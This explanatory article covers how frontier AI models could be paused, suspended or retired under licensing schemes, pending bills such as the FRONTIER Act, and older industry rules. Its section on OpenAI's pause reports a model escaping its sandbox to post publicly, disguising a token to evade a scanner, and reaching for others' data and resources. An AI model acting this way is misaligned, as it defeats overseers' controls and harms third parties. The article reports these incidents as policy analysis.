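# Suspending, restoring and retiring licensed frontier AI models

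## What a licence covers and what it means to stop a deployed model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some lawmakers and researchers want it to be unlawful for developers to train such a model or offer it to users without a licence, meaning official permission. A government that grants licences must also decide who can stop one, for how long, and on what terms the developer gets it back. As of December 2026 the United States has no statute that licenses frontier models, but these practical questions already arise there because in June 2026 its government used export controls in a way that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

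### Frontier models and where they run

The definition of a frontier model determines who would need a licence. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities a new model will have, and they wanted obligations to start before anyone had demonstrated the danger. They conceded that their wording was too loose for a regulation.

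The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, prefers a relative test. It counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as models improve. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 and which was still in committee in late November, uses dollar thresholds instead. It would cover systems that take more than $100 million in computing to train. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an operator that offers the system to others would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. On that description, the bill could miss a new model in its first months on sale, when regulators know least about it.

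For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the numbers produced by training. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a model starts as random values with no useful abilities and gains them by processing massive amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Developers give people access to a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). With an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes the two in a draft statute and adds on-device distribution, where the model runs on the customer's hardware.

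What an order to stop can achieve depends largely on whether the developer hosts the model or has released it for download. With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can turn away all users or only some. Smith points out that once a developer has uploaded a model in full, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can download or modify it. An order to the developer can then end further publication, but it doesn't affect the copies on other people's machines.

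### What a licence does

A licence requires a company to get the government's permission before it acts, whereas ordinary enforcement penalises a company after it has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues found that companies in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking must get permission before they start, report regularly to the government, and follow rules that make the activity safer. In their version of licensing for AI, a developer would keep its licence only as long as it could show that it met a set of safety standards. A regulator would therefore need some way to act when a developer could no longer show this.

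The grounds for licensing an AI model may prove wrong even when the developer has behaved well. Smith noted in 2024 that leading developers were still finding safety problems and new capabilities in their models after training and deployment, because the science of testing was at an early stage. A regulator could therefore grant a licence on the best evidence available and learn a month later that the evidence was wrong.

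### Four things a government can stop

A government that wants to "stop a model" could target the developer's licence, the model's authorisation, a particular deployment or use, or possession of the weights.

A developer's licence permits a company to be in the business, while a model's authorisation covers one model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which has been published as a framework but not yet introduced as a bill, includes both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company would need a charter, reapproved every ten years, and separate federal approval for its high-risk systems before release. A company could therefore keep its charter even if one of its models failed.

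Deployment means making a model available for use by outside customers or within the developer's organisation (internal deployment). One authorised model may have many deployments, and an authority may object to only one of them.

Possession is also a separate matter, because a model that nobody is using still exists as a file that someone could steal or run again. The Federal Select Agent Program is an existing example of controls on possession. It covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but not model weights, and requires most people who hold, use or transfer those agents to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

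Suppose a licensed developer has published the weights of an older model and serves a newer one from its own data centres, both to the public and to its own engineers. An authority learns that the newer model helps criminals break into banks, and forbids public access to it. The developer keeps its licence and the newer model's weights, and may still offer the older model. Its engineers may also go on using the newer model unless the order covers internal deployment. Now suppose the authority revokes the developer's licence instead. The developer may no longer lawfully deploy either model, but everyone who downloaded the older one can still run it. The authority would need a further order to have the weights deleted or handed over, and could enforce it only on copies it could find.

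### The options

No US statute fixes the vocabulary for AI models. Most of the terms come from older licensed industries.

In a voluntary pause, a developer chooses to stop a deployment and may restart it freely. Retirement is also the developer's choice, but it ends the deployment permanently. Under inactive status, the holder keeps the licence but may not use it until the holder meets stated conditions.

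In a suspension, an authority temporarily bans all of a licensed activity but leaves the permission in place. A restriction forbids only some users, uses or channels of access. Revocation ends the permission permanently. EU product law, which is in force, also distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, and recall, which also covers products already supplied.

Reinstatement is the return of permission to operate after a pause, suspension or revocation. An authority rescinds its own suspension order by cancelling it. Lapse is the automatic end of an order or a licence when its time runs out. A developer can resume operating if a suspension order lapses, but must stop if its licence does.

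| Option | Who starts it | Does the permission survive? | What a return requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The developer | Yes | The developer's own decision |
| Inactive status | The developer or an authority, depending on the scheme | Yes, but the holder may not use it | Meeting the stated conditions |
| Restriction | An authority | Yes, with some users, uses or channels closed | The authority lifts the restriction, or it lapses |
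| Suspension | An authority | Yes | The authority rescinds the order, or it lapses |
| Lapse of a licence | Nobody; the term runs out | No | Renewal or a new application |
| Revocation | An authority | No | A new application, if the law allows one |
| Withdrawal or recall (EU product law) | An authority or the supplier | The measure acts on the product, not on a licence | Whatever the measure itself demands |
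| Retirement | The developer | It may, but the deployment ends | A new deployment, with any authorisation the law then requires |

A developer that loses its permission has to make its whole case again, under whatever standards apply by then, while one that keeps it only has to argue about when it may restart.

### Development licences and deployment licences

The distinction between licensing a model's release and licensing its creation goes back at least to 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues described both. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, above voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with the power to fine. In their scheme, a developer needs a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely, much as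 a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. It needs a development licence to build the model. The development licence might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

They gave several reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Thieves or insiders can take a model before its release. Developers let paid testers and their own staff use a model long before the public can, which blurs the line between developing and deploying. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer wants to use them to make other things, such as intellectual property. Approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, but in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

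The same paper considers licensing appropriate only for the highest-risk activities, and warns that it might burden the developers of 2023's models out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that early rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, that regulators without enough expertise could end up serving the industry, and that large incumbents could gain from rules their smaller rivals could not afford to comply with.

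Smith divided the process further, adding a possible licence for the hardware. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model there, then for another licence to deploy it. He also described simpler designs, including a single licence for the whole process, and a deployment licence that depends on how safely the developer had trained the model. Separate licences would let a regulator block a release without stopping training, which it could not do under a single licence unless it had the power to restrict part of that licence.

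### The law in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these designs. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at the American firm Cravath confirm that no comprehensive federal law governs the development or deployment of AI. Older statutes can serve some of the same purposes. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys them and concludes that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. It ranks export controls among the more promising substitutes. Export law is broad, because even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But it generally exempts software that its maker has published without restrictions. Export controls therefore suit hosted models, which developers can switch off anyway, much better than openly released ones.

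The main federal instrument written for frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process is for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"; the Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before this first limited release, which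 may be some time before the public launch. Slaughter and May report that the administration had cut the review from 90 days in response to industry concerns.

The order creates no power to suspend or revoke anything. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws.

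The agencies finished the framework in August 2026, but outsiders have had to judge it from leaks. Semafor reported in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that officials briefed a few technology firms on the framework and told them the White House would not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

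### Whether practice has become licensing

Critics on both the left and the right say that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, although the order denies it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the longest case. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it had done so at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center's argument is that the government acts as a licensing authority because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration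 was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The Center for American Progress also calls the June action a stark contradiction of the order. That claim overstates the conflict with the order's text, since section 3(c) does not affect export law. The center's argument about incentives is stronger. OpenAI broke no known rule by planning an open launch, and it agreed to a request just after seeing a competitor lose two products. A company in that position may comply even when no statute requires it to. The evidence is limited to one intervention and one delayed launch, however, and critics have inferred the link between them. OpenAI has not said that it feared the same treatment.

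The administration is right that, strictly speaking, it has no licensing requirement, because a developer would not break the law simply by skipping the review. The accord that Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a White House unit had set developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It seems unclear what would happen to developers that missed it.

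Without a licensing statute, a government that wants to stop a model must find the power in some older law, and may fail. That helps the developer, but the developer also has no licensing law that sets out what grounds justify a stop, how long it may last or what would end it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

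Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require government approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe this as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. The Act is one of three substantial frontier AI proposals before Congress, along with the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House, and Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

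## Voluntary pauses and inactive status

A developer doesn't need a statute to stop its own model, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. No licence was involved, so OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart. Under a licensing law, a developer might also want to take a model out of service for some months and keep its licence. Some older licensed industries have rules for this, but AI bills do not seem to.

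### Steps short of a full shutdown

A developer has many choices between leaving a model alone and switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams gave an early list of them in *Deployment corrections* (2023). At the time, most work on catastrophic risk dealt with testing before release, and they wanted developers to plan for dangers the tests missed. They sorted the possible responses into five groups.

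| Group | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter dangerous outputs, reduce how much text the model can take into account, limit its autonomy, or stop customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own tasks) |
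| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, offer a narrower version of the model, or cut its access to tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves it |

O'Brien and colleagues intended the list of measures only for hosted models. A developer can combine the measures, for instance by letting outside auditors fine-tune the full model while removing fine-tuning for other customers.

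They illustrated the choice with two invented cases. In one, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and programs that let the model act by itself suddenly become practical. Journalists then find that opposition groups are using such programs to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking.

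In the other case, somebody leaks a rival's model, and people use the leaked copy to write prompts that defeat the filters on the company's hosted model. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but shuts off everyone because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It then trains its defences against the leaked model, tests the result and restores service. In both cases the company decides when the danger has passed, although in the second it may ask outsiders to certify its tests. The company loses that decision only under a moratorium, the last item in the table.

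O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to prepare before anything went wrong. A developer should decide who may order a restriction, what evidence would trigger one, and which decisions software may make on its own because people would be too slow. Its contracts should reserve the right to restrict access. Customers who can't do without the service would need a fallback, such as an older model or human staff.

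Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In its safety policy of May 2025, Anthropic described a similar series of steps for a model whose safeguards fell short. It would first block some responses, switch to a weaker model in the dangerous subject area, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. It would take the model out of service and substitute a less capable one only if such measures could not reduce the risk enough.

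Since 2023, the models have changed more than the tools. Most measures on the 2023 list restrain people who might misuse the model. By 2026 some models worked unattended for hours or days, so developers also had to restrain the model's own actions. Two of the older measures, shorter sessions and a smaller memory for earlier text, would also stop such a model from doing the long tasks it was built to do.

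### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused a model and later returned it to use. The model was a general-purpose system designed to work by itself for very long periods, and it had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was using it internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring, when it began to behave in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

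During the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, an OpenAI model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but switching off the model would not have undone the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method and a series of later records built on it.

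In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers behind an evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. It wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

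OpenAI paused internal deployment because of incidents like these. Many of its controls checked actions one at a time, but a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. Because its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, it trained this model to remember them better.

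Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention by 20 July, several weeks later.

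This is good evidence that a small, monitored deployment can find faults that earlier tests missed, but weaker evidence that the restart was safe. OpenAI chose the replayed cases itself, published no detection rates and named no outside reviewer. It also conceded that the model might not attempt the same misconduct in a replay, which makes a clean result harder to interpret. A licensing authority would probably want the detection rates. It might also disagree about severity, because one of the actions OpenAI classed as minor was an unsuccessful attempt to access other employees' computing resources.

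### Pausing training and shelving a release

OpenAI's next pause concerned training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to better-secured environments. OpenAI assessed each workload before letting it resume, and prioritized safety research in the move. *Path to Astra*, published in September, dates the restart of OpenAI's largest planned run to 28 August.

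A training pause doesn't by itself affect models already in use. Under the two-licence scheme that Anderljung and colleagues described, pausing training would concern the development licence, and stopping an existing service the deployment licence.

Shelving an unreleased model differs from pausing a released one because there is no public deployment to pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Under a licensing law, OpenAI could have held back its application or left an approval unused.

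A developer has to show different things before resuming, depending on what it paused. After a deployment pause, it mainly has to show that it has fixed the fault that appeared in use. After the August training pause, OpenAI had to satisfy itself that the training environment was secure. A shelved model would have to pass its first full review.

### Promises to pause

OpenAI decided on these pauses as problems arose, while Anthropic had promised some of its pauses in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to stated levels of capability. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, Anthropic would pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that already required stronger security, and resume when that security was in place. If it could not protect a dangerous model's weights even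 with interim measures, it would delete the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced the general promise with two narrower ones. Both concerned "highly capable" models, defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the first, if Anthropic had such a model or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. This promise would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Version 3.0 did not oblige Anthropic to pause because of risk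 in any other situation.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also cited security standards that no company could meet alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave "heightened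 competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The old commitment had made such a release embarrassing, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

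However, they noted that the earlier promise had always contained an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards.

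In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, goes a little further, stating that outside the listed situations Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It is hard to see how anyone could hold the company to this intention.

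The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned a firm promise. But Anthropic had publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund found that it did not correct people who took this as binding. For a lawmaker, the important fact may be that Anthropic could make the change by itself. It had revised version 3.0 four times by July. If a promise to pause were a condition of a licence, the developer would need the authority's consent to weaken it.

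### How older industries treat unused permission

California law lets health professionals with a current licence apply to make it inactive (Business and Professions Code, sections 700 to 704). The board must grant the request if the applicant pays the normal renewal fee, unless it has suspended or revoked the licence or restricted it as a punishment. While the licence is inactive, the holder may not engage in "any activity for which an active license or certificate is required".

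Inactive holders renew on the same schedule as active ones and pay the same fee unless their board has set a lower one, but they don't have to take continuing education courses. To return to practice, a holder pays the renewal fee and completes the courses required for a single renewal period, if the board requires courses for active licences. The law waives the fee for doctors who return solely to do voluntary, unpaid work. These sections set no maximum period of inactivity, and they require no more courses after ten years away than after two.

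EU medicines law deals with the same problem through a time limit. Under Article 14 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, a medicine that the European Commission has authorised for the whole Union loses its authorisation if the company doesn't put it on the market within three years of authorisation, or if it was once on sale but is "no longer actually present on the market for three consecutive years". The European Medicines Agency reads the rule generously and accepts sales of one pack size in one member state as enough to keep the authorisation valid. The Commission can grant exemptions in exceptional circumstances and on public health grounds, which might cover a product that governments want to keep available for emergencies.

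During the three years, the company still owes the agency annual fees and safety reports. It must also give notice of an interruption in supply, normally two months ahead. It may resume sales at any time without a new approval if it has kept the authorisation up to date. Once the authorisation lapses, the company has to apply again and pay the application fee.

The EU rule limits how long a permission can remain valid without use. Strictly, it does not create an inactive status, because the company keeps the right to sell while the permission is valid. California bans use during inactive status but sets no time limit. A rule for AI models could combine California's ban with the EU's time limit. In 2023 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2004 regulation, so the EU rule may change.

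### Analysis: what inactive status for a model would require

No AI bill or proposal appears to contain an equivalent. The accounts of the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and Representative Jayapal's charter framework cover approving and blocking models, but describe no separate status for an approved model that its developer has chosen to pause. The nearest ideas, both from outside legislation, are the moratorium in O'Brien and colleagues' list and Anthropic's former rule that it could redeploy a model once it had met the missing safety standard. The following answers are therefore analysis, and no law or bill requires them.

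Internal use is the hardest part of defining inactive status. If "inactive" meant only that the public had no access, OpenAI's long-running model would have counted as inactive throughout, although all the reported trouble happened inside the company. Inactive status should therefore cover internal deployment. But a total ban on running the model would stop the developer from repairing it. OpenAI, for example, had to run its model again to test the new safeguards. A sensible rule would let named staff run an inactive model only for testing and repair, in an isolated environment, and would require them to keep logs. The rule would also have to cover models fine-tuned from the inactive one. Otherwise the developer could sell almost the same model under another name.

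Thieves could still steal an inactive model's weights, so security should stay at the level the active licence required. Anthropic once proposed storing weights in a single-purpose, isolated network as an interim measure, which would suit a model that only a few testers need to reach. If the developer can't meet the security standard, the model shouldn't have inactive status, and the authority would have to consider ordering the developer to delete the weights.

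The developer should also still have to report any theft, attempted theft or unauthorised use of the model, as well as any harm from when the model was active, which may only come to light later. For example, the speedrun submission kept affecting other people's work after OpenAI had closed it.

California by default charges the same fee for active and inactive licences. This makes some sense for AI, because an authority would still have to inspect the storage and read the reports. But it would have fewer users and uses to supervise, so a lower fee that covers the cost of this work seems fairer. A high fee might also discourage developers from pausing.

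Three years is probably too long for an inactive model to keep its permission. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, such as better prompts and new tools, so the original safety tests go out of date even if the weights don't change. O'Brien and colleagues' case of the leaked rival shows that safeguards can also fail because of another developer's model. According to Anthropic's later changelog, its 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of such improvements. An authority could use the same interval. A developer returning within six months would have to show that it had fixed the fault behind the pause, and one returning later would have to repeat the full safety assessment. The permission would lapse after about a year unless the authority extended it for a stated reason, such as a nearly complete repair. The developer would still have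 to protect the weights after the permission lapsed.

Somebody also has to decide whether the new tests are good enough. Drug trials offer a precedent for pauses that a company begins and outsiders help to end. O'Brien and colleagues recount that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill. In such cases, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. Requiring this kind of outside approval would be excessive for a developer that paused a model to save money, but reasonable for one that paused it because of a dangerous fault. The developer should therefore have to state its reason when it declares the model inactive.

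### Analysis: a developer under investigation

Suppose a licensed developer learns that the authority is investigating whether its model helped criminals break into banks, and declares the model inactive the next day. Public access ends at once, which is a real benefit and may be quicker than an ordered suspension. But the developer may also hope that the authority will drop the case because there's no longer a deployment to investigate. It could delete the logs as part of the closure, avoid a suspension on its record, and bring the model back six months later, when attention has faded.

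California's rules block only part of this plan. Section 701 denies inactive status to people a board has already punished, but it doesn't mention people under investigation, so a doctor could apparently go inactive while a complaint is pending. The doctor would still hold a licence, however, and the board could still act against it. Under section 118 of the same code, a board can also start or continue disciplinary proceedings after a licence has expired, or after the holder has surrendered it without the board's written consent, for as long as the holder could still renew or restore it.

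An AI law could likewise have the authority accept the declaration immediately, since refusing it would keep a possibly dangerous model in use. The investigation would continue as if the model were active. As soon as the developer knew of the investigation, it would have to preserve the logs, weights and test results. Investigators would need a right to run the model. The developer could not reactivate the model, move its licence to another company or delete the weights without the authority's consent. The authority would also keep its power to suspend the licence formally, which it might need if it suspected that staff were still using the model.

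These rules could also delay an honest developer. If it paused a model as a precaution and an investigation opened a week later, it would need consent to restart, and a slow authority could keep a harmless model off the market for months. A deadline would help. For example, the authority could have 30 days to allow the return or issue a suspension order with reasons that the developer could challenge.

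## Suspension by government order

Two House bills from July 2026 and a draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers in October would create an explicit power to suspend AI models. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal judge. None of these proposals would require a developer to get a licence for each model, so a suspension would interrupt something the developer could otherwise do without permission.

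### When the Secretary of Commerce could act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed design. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power applies to any company, regardless of revenue, that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

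The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must also come from one of the listed behaviors. The model might give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk.

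All of the harm must arise from a single incident. The Secretary could act if a model could help criminals steal $2 billion from one bank, but might have no case if it could help them steal $20 million from each of a hundred banks, unless the thefts were close enough together to count as one incident.

The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is a year away, and on that reading almost any catastrophic risk would qualify. A developer would argue that the harm itself has to be close, and a court would have to decide. Section 8 also doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the risk against the model's benefits or the disruption to its customers. The outside assessors would have to do some of that weighing, because their standard for adequate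 protection is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The finding must be in writing and include the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the department must apply them first and attach the results. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, but may overrule that official's advice.

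### The 72-hour referral

Much of the Secretary's information would come from independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that assess the risk controls of very large developers. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the IVO would report at least every six months.

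If an IVO determines that a model's weak protections pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours run from the determination, so an IVO that takes three weeks to reach one would not miss the deadline. A separate rule gives it some reason to decide sooner. When an IVO decides that new information has undermined a favourable report, it has seven days to send a supplement, in which it must say whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk.

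The bill gives IVOs reasons to point out faults in a model's protections. People harmed in a catastrophe generally could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. But the IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protections, unless it had already identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix.

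The Secretary may decline to act on a referral, and may also act without one. The power to act without a referral matters for smaller frontier developers, which would have no IVO. For those companies, the government would depend more on incident reports. Every frontier developer would have to file a report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights, had occurred.

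### What an order could cover

A FRONTIER Act order can cover all of a developer's activity with a model or only part of it. The Secretary could bar use by certain people, for certain purposes or through a certain channel, for instance by closing the API while leaving a consumer app open. The order could also forbid the developer to serve the model unless a particular safeguard, such as a monitor, is running.

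By default, an order also covers models made by changing the suspended model's weights. The bill's examples include fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network), quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and merging with another model. An order also covers models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings, but only if the developer makes them after receiving the order. If a developer trained a small model on a large model's outputs in March and received an order against the large model in April, the small model would stay in service unless the Secretary named it in the order or amended the order to include it.

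An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A cloud company that knew of the order and kept serving the model for the developer would probably be bound, but someone who had downloaded open weights a year earlier and ran them independently probably would not.

### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The full finding and the technical assessment can come later. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this. The Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too close to wait, but must explain why in writing and give the developer the same chance promptly afterwards.

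The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must identify the model, describe the conduct behind the risk, set a timeline for compliance and list the criteria for rescission. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how.

The developer then has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The department must show the developer all the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary may choose an officer to run the hearing, so the department that issued the order would also judge it.

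A provisional order lapses 45 days after service or, if the developer asked for a hearing in time, seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever is sooner. It also ends if a final order replaces it. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect. The Secretary must first make a full written finding, and must either decide the developer's hearing request or, if there was none, wait for the ten days to pass. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a fresh finding on the current facts. The bill puts no limit on the number of renewals.

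If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, the latest possible dates depend on whether and when the developer asks for a hearing.

| Latest date | Request on day 10 | Request on day 1 | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's hearing decision | Day 40 | Day 31 | No hearing |
| End of the provisional order | Day 45 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Lapse of a final order issued on that last day | Day 135 | Day 128 | Day 135 |
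| Lapse after one full renewal | Day 225 | Day 218 | Day 225 |

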